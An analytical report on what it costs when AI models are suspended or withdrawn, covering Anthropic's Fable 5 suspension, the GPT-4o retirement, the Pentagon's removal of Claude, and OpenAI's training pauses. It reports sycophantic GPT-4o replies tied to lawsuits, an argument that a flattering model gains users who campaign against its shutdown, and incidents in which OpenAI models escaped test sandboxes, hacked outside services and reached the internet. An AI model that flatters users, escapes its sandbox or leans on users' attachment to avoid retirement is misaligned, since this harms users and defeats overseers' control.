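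The launch week is a poor baseline too, because it included about three days with Fable and three without, and because people try a new model out of curiosity. At the end of June, Anthropic's share was only 1.5 percentage points lower than in the week before the launch. OpenRouter's total traffic had grown from 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens over that period, so Anthropic was receiving about 23% more tokens than before.

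OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Tunguz notes that its rankings leave out requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This omission is large, because OpenAI has a share of under 5% in the rankings but was earning about $40 billion a year by August. OpenRouter's users have also set up their software to work with many models, so they can switch more easily than a company with a contract for one.

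Even a perfect count of market shares would miss the most common response, which was to move from Fable to Opus 4.8, because those developers stayed with Anthropic. The data give some idea of how much business Anthropic lost to rivals, but little idea of how much worse off its customers were.

### Anthropic's revenue and reputation

On 27 May, before Fable's release, Kwok reported in *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story* that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter ending in June. According to Fortune (2026), the preliminary result was about $11.5 billion. That was more than 140% above the previous quarter (Axios, *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026).

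Revenue might have grown even faster without the suspension, so beating the forecast doesn't mean the suspension cost nothing. Hammond writes that growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue, a month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The company has not published a monthly breakdown that would show how much growth slowed in June.

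Anthropic could lose revenue even if it kept every customer, because a customer who sent the same requests to Opus 4.8 paid half as much for them. The customer saved the money that Anthropic lost this way, so adding all of it to the customers' losses would count some of the damage twice.

Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. In July 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic for AI, 1.1 points more than in June, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Growth did slow over the summer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% above the second quarter. It attributes the slowdown to Fable's data-retention rules, disappointment with several Opus models and stronger competition, and does not list the June suspension as a cause.

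Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing describes the June suspension and warns investors that the government could do something similar again. According to the prospectus, such measures could cause "significant reputational harm", whatever their outcome. The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but that phrase refers to the events of February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and not to the cost of suspending Fable.

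Companies write such sections to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list what could go wrong rather than what is likely to. The reputational harm may still be real. *Quantitative Analysis* followed discussions on Hacker News and Reddit and found that most of the anger was at first directed at the government. By 2 July more of it was directed at Anthropic, because Fable had come back with tighter limits and a plan to charge subscribers extra. People on these forums are not typical customers, and much of their annoyance was about Anthropic's pricing.

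### A forecast made during the suspension

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a financial model of Anthropic before the suspension and reran it on 18 June, while both AI models were still off. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the damage as it looked then.

| Forecast | Before the suspension | On 18 June | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not yet known |
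| Chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% | Anthropic listed in November 2026 |
| Median date of the listing | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Priced on 18 November |
| Market value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | Due in February 2027 |
| Median date of Fable's return | Not asked | 22 July 2026 | 1 July |

FutureSearch left its revenue forecast unchanged because Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order had spared. It expected the order to harm Anthropic by complicating its listing. A company has to disclose a government order against its best product in its prospectus, regulators may ask about it, and a delay of a few weeks could have pushed the listing into the next year. In the worst tenth of forecast outcomes, the listing took place in April 2028 or later, compared with May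 2027 or later in the forecast made before the suspension.

That delay did not happen, and Anthropic priced its shares about four weeks before FutureSearch's median date. But a single listing can't show whether 88% or 78% was the better forecast, because a listing was likely under both. FutureSearch ran its model again after the government lifted the controls, and the median date moved into November, which turned out to be right.

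After the suspension, FutureSearch lowered the bottom of its range for Anthropic's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. So far the lower figure looks too pessimistic. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, near the June range's upper end of $1.84 trillion. The share price has since swung widely, and FutureSearch's forecast is for February.

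Some of the changes between the two forecasts were unrelated to Fable. FutureSearch raised its median valuation because SpaceX had just sold shares at a high price, which made investors view other large technology companies more favourably. The forecast is most useful as a record of what an informed outsider expected at the time, which was a higher risk of bad outcomes and no change in the sales of the rest of the business.

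### The three-day objection

Forrester and Gartner both considered the damage to businesses small because Fable had been available for only three days. Many organisations were testing it, but most had not yet built it into their products, so Forrester thought a substantial effect on enterprise teams was unlikely. A critic could fairly conclude that the case is weak evidence of what it would cost to withdraw a model that people have relied on for a year.

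The objection is strong because a company that had adopted Fable on Wednesday could undo the change on Saturday, while its staff still remembered the old arrangement and the old settings still worked. Retained value was high partly because so little time had passed. After a year, the same company might have planned its projects around tasks that only Fable could finish, and might have fewer people able to take them over. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that was the number of people who could use it, whether or not they had come to depend on it.

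Security teams at Glasswing partners had been using a similar model, Mythos Preview, since April. By late May, according to InfoQ, they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within a month. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them serious. At the partners' pace, 18 days without any such model would have delayed the discovery of about 6,000 serious vulnerabilities.

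The actual delay was probably much smaller. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic left all its other models running, presumably including Mythos Preview. Anthropic had told partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. A partner that still had access to the preview could therefore return to a nearly equal model at a higher price. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic had invited into Glasswing in early June may have had the most to lose, since they had less experience with the preview and might have been waiting to begin.

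The longer use of Mythos Preview shows that people had come to value this kind of ability, but it doesn't show what happens when they lose it, because the government didn't suspend the preview. Two months after Fable's release, about 89% of businesses' spending on Anthropic still went to something other than Fable, according to Ramp. A suspension in August would have disrupted more established work than the one in June, but most of Anthropic's business customers would still have done most of their work on other models.

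### The missing estimate of customers' losses

No one appears to have published a dollar estimate of what the suspension cost customers. Analysts who wrote about it described the risks, and the available figures concern Anthropic's own revenue, market share and value to investors. Parametrix estimated the cost of the AWS outage within days, but it insures cloud downtime and so has a reason to measure cloud failures. Customers who could switch to Opus also had little reason to file a claim over the suspension.

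Ramp's data allow a rough estimate of how much spending customers had to redirect. If Anthropic's annualised revenue in June was halfway between the figures for May and July, it was about $56 billion, or $2.8 billion over 18 days. If customers would have spent 11% of that on Fable, the share the model eventually reached, they had to redirect about $300 million.

Customers' losses depend on how much the work was worth to them. In the earlier example, a firm whose work was worth five times its Fable bill lost $200 for every $1,000 it would have spent. At that rate, customers lost about $60 million in total. If the work was worth ten times the bill, they lost about $270 million, and if it was worth only three times as much, they gained slightly.

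These totals are probably too high for June, because few companies would have moved 11% of their spending to a model in its first weeks. They also leave out switching costs, Mythos 5 users and any flaw that attackers found first. Even so, $270 million over 18 days is less than half of the $575 million midpoint of Parametrix's estimate for the AWS outage, which lasted less than a day.

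## The retirement of GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, then the default model, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was available immediately and was better at most tasks, so little work had to stop. Many users still protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT again and did not bring it back. Some users felt they had lost a companion, a loss that estimates of outage costs don't include.

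### Two removals and a separate timetable for developers

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users got no notice of its removal. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from an account as soon as that account received GPT-5, and that old conversations opened in the nearest new equivalent.

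Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the Plus plan. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again. Free users did not get it back.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and better help with creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

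OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1% represented. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% would be about 700,000 people. The share must have been higher among people who could still choose GPT-4o, because free users had lost it almost six months earlier. If 5% of users paid, which is only a guess, about 2% of paying users chose it each day.

Developers use OpenAI's models through its API, which is separate from ChatGPT, and neither removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT ended their access. OpenAI has been ending API access one version at a time. It shut down the version tuned for chat in mid-February 2026, after about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat. The original version, from May 2024, was due to be shut down on 23 October. OpenAI's timetable for developers lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the last two standard versions. OpenAI gave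 three months' notice for these too, although on the same page it promises at least six for generally available models.

A determined user could therefore still reach a version of GPT-4o through other software after February 2026, but not quite the version they had used. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later chat version, and the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024.

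### What users said they had lost

Users' losses were both professional and personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions broken workflows and users who suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. In a Reddit post that drew 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, tried to measure how common each kind of complaint was. The study covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and sorted every post using ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the categories.

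The practical complaints came from people who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, written prompts to suit it and built routines around its answers. One called it a partner in a creative business. In the cost formula, rewriting those prompts is a switching cost. Users who were attached to the model had a different complaint. One had named the chatbot Rui and felt that it was no longer Rui on any other model, even with the same app and saved conversations.

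Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller language model related to GPT-4o. Of these posts, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could fall into two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support, continuity of a relationship | 37% |
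| Manner and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equal substitute | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

These percentages are approximate. So far Wu has compared how the models sorted the reasons with one human reader's sorting on only 200 posts, and the two agreed moderately well. Both studies also cover only people who joined the protest, so neither can show how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

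*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), the smallest of the studies, collected 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But there were only 74 Japanese posts, nearly all from one website, so the gap could as easily reflect who happened to be posting there.

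*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new model could do less, but this interpretation is too simple. Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued certain things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). A novelist who finds the new model's dialogue wooden has lost a capability, even if the new model is better at mathematics.

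Other models inspired such feelings too. Platformer reports that about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco five days before the GPT-5 launch. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and the model's fans complained that its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### A loss without downtime

ChatGPT kept working throughout the August change. Someone who used it to summarise reports could continue in the same window with a better model, so retained value for that job was about 1 or higher. Developers also had a financial reason to switch. According to VentureBeat, the newer GPT-5.1 cost half as much as GPT-4o for input text and the same for output text.

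People lost time in an ordinary outage, such as ChatGPT's in June 2025, but they got the same model back and could catch up. A person who had talked to GPT-4o every evening lost no time in August, but the replacement might keep little of what that person valued, and there was nothing to catch up on later. A refund would have returned the $20 subscription without bringing back the companion. Of the 27,560 posts in Wu's study that made a demand, only about 1% asked for compensation or some other remedy.

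Some users have continued to feel the loss. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that people were already building their own imitations of GPT-4o before the February retirement. Eight months after the retirement, users were still campaigning to save the model, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as an archive, so that OpenAI would not have to keep running it. These are the most committed users, though, and nobody seems to have followed a broader group to see how many adjusted within a few weeks.

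Some users may be better off without GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired the model, the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). A victim-support group had compiled about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, and The Decoder reports that most involved GPT-4o. A full estimate of the retirement's cost would subtract the harm it prevented, which is no easier to price than the companionship users lost.

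### Putting a price on it

Business-interruption figures are calculated from revenue, so they leave out the loss to people who chatted with GPT-4o at home and earned nothing from it. OpenAI's own accounts would show a loss only if subscribers cancelled. Neither would include the loss to a subscriber who missed GPT-4o every day but didn't cancel.

National statistics have the same gap, since GDP records what people pay for a service, not how much they value it. Economists can measure the difference by asking what payment someone would accept to give the service up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American AI users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500.

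No single answer reveals a person's price, but together the answers show what share of users would refuse each amount. The average follows from those shares:

**Average price = sum, over each dollar from $1 to $500, of the share of users who would refuse that amount**

Someone who would settle for $30 refuses nearly every offer below that and accepts every offer above it, so they add about $30 to the total. The average was $124.50 a month, but the median was about $11. The 12 per cent who refused even $500 account for roughly half of the average, although the calculation caps the value of their access at $500 each.

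To value a single model, a survey would have to ask how much money people would accept to give up GPT-4o for a month while keeping every other model. OpenAI could have asked its subscribers this between August and February, but no such survey appears to exist. The answers about AI as a whole give a rough idea of the scale. If GPT-4o had 700,000 daily users and each valued it at $11 a month, the loss would be $7.7 million a month. At $124.50 each it would be $87 million, and at $500 each, $350 million. All three are below $575 million, the midpoint of Parametrix's estimate for the day-long AWS outage, but a loss of $87 million a month would pass that midpoint in the seventh month.

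Most GPT-4o users probably belong near the bottom of that range or below it, because they still had access to every other chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several AI tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, which may mean that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. But no other chatbot could replace GPT-4o for the protesters, and an average can fail to reflect users like them.

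The method is weakest for these people. If even one person would not give up the model for any sum, the uncapped average is infinite, so the total depends on where researchers set the cap. The offers were also hypothetical, and it is easy to turn down $500 that no one will actually pay. Paying some users to go without the model, and checking that they did, would give better evidence. The yearly loss from a permanent shutdown might well be more than twelve times the loss from one month without the model, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. And a person who depends on a chatbot that feeds their delusions might demand a very high price to give it up, which an economist would record as a large benefit.

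### Protest as a separate obstacle

OpenAI reversed the first removal in about a day, before anyone had shown a substantial loss of output, and no one has shown one since. The AWS outage two months later did far more measurable damage, but John McManus wrote in The Irish Times that people shrugged.

The protest may partly have reflected a loss that economists were not measuring, since grief over a companion is a real loss. But part of the anger was about how OpenAI had acted. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest language about force, the share was 52%. Expressions of grief did not rise in the same way. These are correlations in a small sample, but they suggest that some people would have objected to how the change was made even if they had lost very little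 by it.

Altman seems to have accepted that criticism. He said that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work was a mistake. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the return of GPT-4o to the backlash.

The second protest was larger and failed. According to Wu, posts under the hashtag peaked around the February retirement, when only one user in a thousand still chose the model each day, according to OpenAI. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition. This time OpenAI had given notice, most users had already moved to newer models, and the lawsuits had made it riskier to keep GPT-4o running. So the amount of protest was a poor guide to how many people were affected and whether the company would give way. OpenAI has since allowed more time for some retirements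 from ChatGPT. Its release notes gave users of GPT-4.5 30 days and users of a model called o3 90 days.

This matters most when a company withdraws a model because it is unsafe. OpenAI had already rolled back one update to GPT-4o, in April 2025, because it made the replies too flattering. VentureBeat describes an argument that training a model to please people can build a loyal following that then campaigns to keep it, as if the model were defending itself through its users. This can happen without the model intending it. An OpenAI employee known as Roon took the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence that the model was unsafe. The campaign also fits Oliver Sourbut's expectation that emotional dependence would be among the first obstacles to unplugging an AI.

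Naito concludes that companies should measure attachment early and let old and new models overlap for a while. Platformer recommends giving users at least several months' notice, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. If there is such a risk, a company would have to withdraw the model as abruptly as OpenAI did in August 2025, and could expect a similar reaction from its most attached users.

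## The US government's removal of Claude from its own systems

Companies that had just adopted Fable 5 could go back to the model they had used a few days earlier. US military and intelligence agencies could not do this when the government banned Claude in February 2026, because they had used Anthropic's models since 2024 and had built other software around them. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude and had not quite finished by the deadline. Other customers kept their access, so the case shows how hard it is for one heavily dependent user to switch, but not what would happen if everyone had to switch at once.

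### The orders and the court rulings

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a company from supplying sensitive military systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell in the first days of September.

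Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The California court blocked one designation in March and ruled on 27 August that both it and the public orders of 27 February were unlawful, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The federal appeals court in Washington, which handles challenges under the other law, refused in April to pause the second designation, according to MeriTalk. It upheld that designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s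 Case Next?*).

### Agencies that stopped at once

Most civilian agencies had no phase-out. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services, which was about to disable Claude, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally an agency would do this before setting a date for removal. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

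Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what these agencies lost. The government-wide agreement to supply Claude dated only from August 2025, so many agencies had probably not had time to build much around it. Their silence is weak evidence that the losses were small, because an agency that had just announced its support for the president's order had little reason to complain about its effects.

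The Pentagon got six months to stop using Claude because it was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Comparing the civilian agencies with the Pentagon can't show how much the notice helped, because the Pentagon also had the most to lose from the removal.

### How deeply the Pentagon had embedded Claude

Claude was one of only two large generative AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the only one near the frontier, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). A defence official said this was partly because Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's servers, which make up the largest part of the military's cloud, while its rivals had been developed on other companies' servers and chips.

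Military staff used Claude to analyse information, help plan operations and write software, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story in Air Force Times. Some had built their own agents to search large amounts of data. Claude also worked inside Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon.

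The Pentagon did not know how much it depended on Claude. Defense One reported in February that the Pentagon was asking military commands to describe how they used Anthropic's tools while it was threatening to ban those tools.

### What takes minutes and what takes months

Installing a different model is easy, but the work on everything around the model takes longer. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the installation takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir called it simple.

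A replacement needs security approval before anyone can use it on a classified network. Anthropic's own top-secret clearance had taken 18 months of vetting. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Some of this work would have been necessary even without the ban. AI models on military networks don't update automatically, so to get a better Claude, the Pentagon had to install a new model, and it and its cloud suppliers tested each one before approving it. If the Pentagon would have upgraded Claude during 2026, the extra cost of the ban is the difference between the cost of approving an unfamiliar supplier's first model and the cost of approving a familiar supplier's next one.

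Custom integration was the main problem for Maven, which contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, but the reporters could not find out how long that would take (The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026)). Defense One's sources expected that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and work out again how to share it with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude. Operators would then have to check that the new model behaved as expected.

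A prompt that makes Claude produce a clean list of ships may make another model add commentary, and the next program in the chain may then fail to read the list. Every workflow therefore needs a check, even if it turns out to need no changes.

Changes in staff habits are harder to schedule. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check, and the heaviest users had the most to relearn with a new model. Kahn, who studies how people come to trust machines too much, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

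Until replacements for Claude were ready, some staff worked without one. An official told Reuters that people were searching large datasets by hand, sometimes with Microsoft Excel. An IT contractor complained that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave different answers to the same question.

### How long the replacement took

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban. OpenAI and xAI soon had approval for classified work, while Google started with unclassified networks, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*. But the models were not yet ready for use. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools being used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic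 Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo justifying the designation, has given the best account of the outcome. He told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved months earlier.

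| Who | When | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed people familiar with the dispute | February | Three months to more than a year |
| Joe Saunders, military contractor | March | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system |
| Trade groups supporting Anthropic | April | At least six months for some contractors' products |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon | September | 90% finished after six and a half months |

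If Michael is right, the longest forecasts were too pessimistic for most of the work. Saunders was describing the normal process, and the Pentagon could speed up its own approvals. OpenAI, Google and xAI had also held Pentagon contracts since July 2025, which gave them a head start. But Michael had a strong incentive to present the change as a success, and "transitioned" does not necessarily mean that a new system works as well as the old one or has passed all the usual checks.

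The last 10% of the removal work missed the deadline. The removal order allowed temporary exemptions in rare cases where no alternative existed, but it isn't clear whether the remaining systems had them. These systems may have been the hardest to change, in which case that 10% would account for much more than 10% of the cost.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic", and that Grok was much faster. He may well be right, but the Claude they remembered was an older model, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both improved their products since. To measure what the Pentagon lost, one would have to compare ChatGPT with the Claude model the Pentagon could have been using by September.

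Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That twelvefold difference does not measure the cost of losing Claude either, because the official blamed the military's own AI platform. The platform did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, which would have made Claude less useful there too.

### The cost to contractors

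The ban also applied to companies that work for the Pentagon, and they had less time. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, describes contracting officers who wanted companies to start complying within days or weeks. The designation covered anything a contractor used to carry out its contract, so even a firm that had never sold Claude to the military had to find out whether Claude had written or tested any part of its product. Firms often couldn't tell.

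Some of TechNet's members had found no good substitute for Claude for certain tasks, and some would need at least six months of development to make a replacement as secure. Ten start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work within about a week and were looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Stopping is much faster than replacing, and nobody has reported how long it took these start-ups to replace Claude.

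TechNet was supporting Anthropic in court and had reason to stress the burden. Some of that burden came from the legal ban, and switching off a model would not cause it. Code that Claude wrote last year still runs when Claude is gone, so a contractor has to trace it only if the government objects to where it came from.

### No published total

No one appears to have published a dollar figure for the whole removal. Saunders called the cost substantial, and a senior official conceded beforehand that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive (Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026)), but neither gave an amount. TechNet's brief also gives no figure, although a large one would have helped its case.

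Neither of two dollar figures in the coverage measures the cost of the removal. The $200 million that Anthropic could have earned at most from its two-year Pentagon agreement is revenue it may have lost, some of which rivals probably gained. The $1 billion that Palantir's Maven-related contracts could exceed is the price of the whole Maven system and related work, most of which did not depend on which language model Palantir used.

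The cost of removing Claude is mainly the working hours of engineers, security reviewers and users at hundreds of offices and companies, and much of it would appear in their accounts as ordinary salaries. Parametrix could use downtime records to estimate the cost of the AWS outage, but most of the Pentagon's services kept running while people rebuilt them.

### What notice is worth

If a replacement is as good as the original, the cost of removing an embedded model has two parts:

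**Cost of removal = rebuilding cost + (rebuilding time − notice) × value per hour × (1 − retained value)**

The first bracket is zero if the notice period is longer than the time needed to rebuild. Retained value here is what staff can achieve with the temporary fallback, such as Excel. Staff make up none of the lost work later.

Suppose an office does work worth $10,000 an hour with an embedded model. Moving to another model takes 20 engineers six months, or about 1,000 working hours. At $200,000 a year each, they cost $2 million. Without any AI, the staff can do 40% of their normal work.

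| Event (invented) | Lost work | Rebuilding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour outage, half the work made up later | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Removal with no notice | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Removal with three months' notice | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Removal with six months' notice | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |

Six months' notice cuts the cost by three-quarters. Longer notice would save more only if it let the office combine the change with an upgrade it was already planning. If the new model did the job only 95% as well, the office would also lose about $1 million a year for as long as the difference lasted.

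Advance notice helps only people who use it to prepare. In March some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude, according to Air Force Times, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. By contrast, the Marine Corps told Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*).

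Waiting can be sensible, because a settlement would make the rebuilding unnecessary. In the invented office, a manager who starts at once spends $1 million if a settlement comes after three months and $2 million if it never comes. A manager who waits three months spends nothing if the settlement comes by then, but loses $5 million if it never comes. Waiting has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a settlement within those three months is above 75%. An order that people believe is final therefore costs less to carry out than one they expect to be reversed, and the court cases sustained that expectation throughout the phase-out.

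Some of the spending on rebuilding may also save money later. Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. In Fortune (2026), he said Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how dependent they might be on one supplier. The department now uses several models, and generals have called smaller defence AI companies, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). If staff keep their workflows usable with more than one model, the next removal should be cheaper.

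### Why outage figures miss the rebuilding

During a 12-hour outage, almost nobody starts a six-month move to another model, because the old one will be back by the evening. People wait, so the loss figure includes lost work but almost no switching cost. In the example, the best-planned removal costs 33 times as much as the outage, even though no work stops, and the removal without notice costs 133 times as much.

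Multiplying the outage figure by a longer period doesn't help here either, because a removal with full notice has no hours of downtime to multiply by. Its cost depends on how much software people have to change. An outage figure can therefore be far too low for uses as deeply embedded as Maven, but it is more likely to be too high for someone who only opens Claude in a browser and has nothing to rebuild.

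A phase-out also has a drawback that the formula leaves out: the model keeps running. The military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk. Six more months of use might be unacceptable if a model were dangerous. But if the Pentagon had lost Claude in February as abruptly as customers later lost Fable 5, it might have gone three months or longer without a comparable model on its classified networks, by the estimate of Defense One's sources.

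Anthropic could not have imposed such a halt on the Pentagon. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company cannot reach or shut down a model once it is on the military's systems. Only the military and its contractors could turn those copies off, and they would then have to work without them.

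## Halting a whole class of AI work

In the summer of 2026, and again that September, OpenAI halted some training and research on its most capable models because models had got out of the environments in which it was training or testing them. ChatGPT stayed online both times. No company or government has stopped all frontier inference, which would cost far more because the models people would normally switch to would stop as well.

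### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI first stopped frontier inference in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time before letting them resume.

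OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. When OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, partly because an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

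The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Chinese newspaper article *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and the API for outside developers kept working normally.

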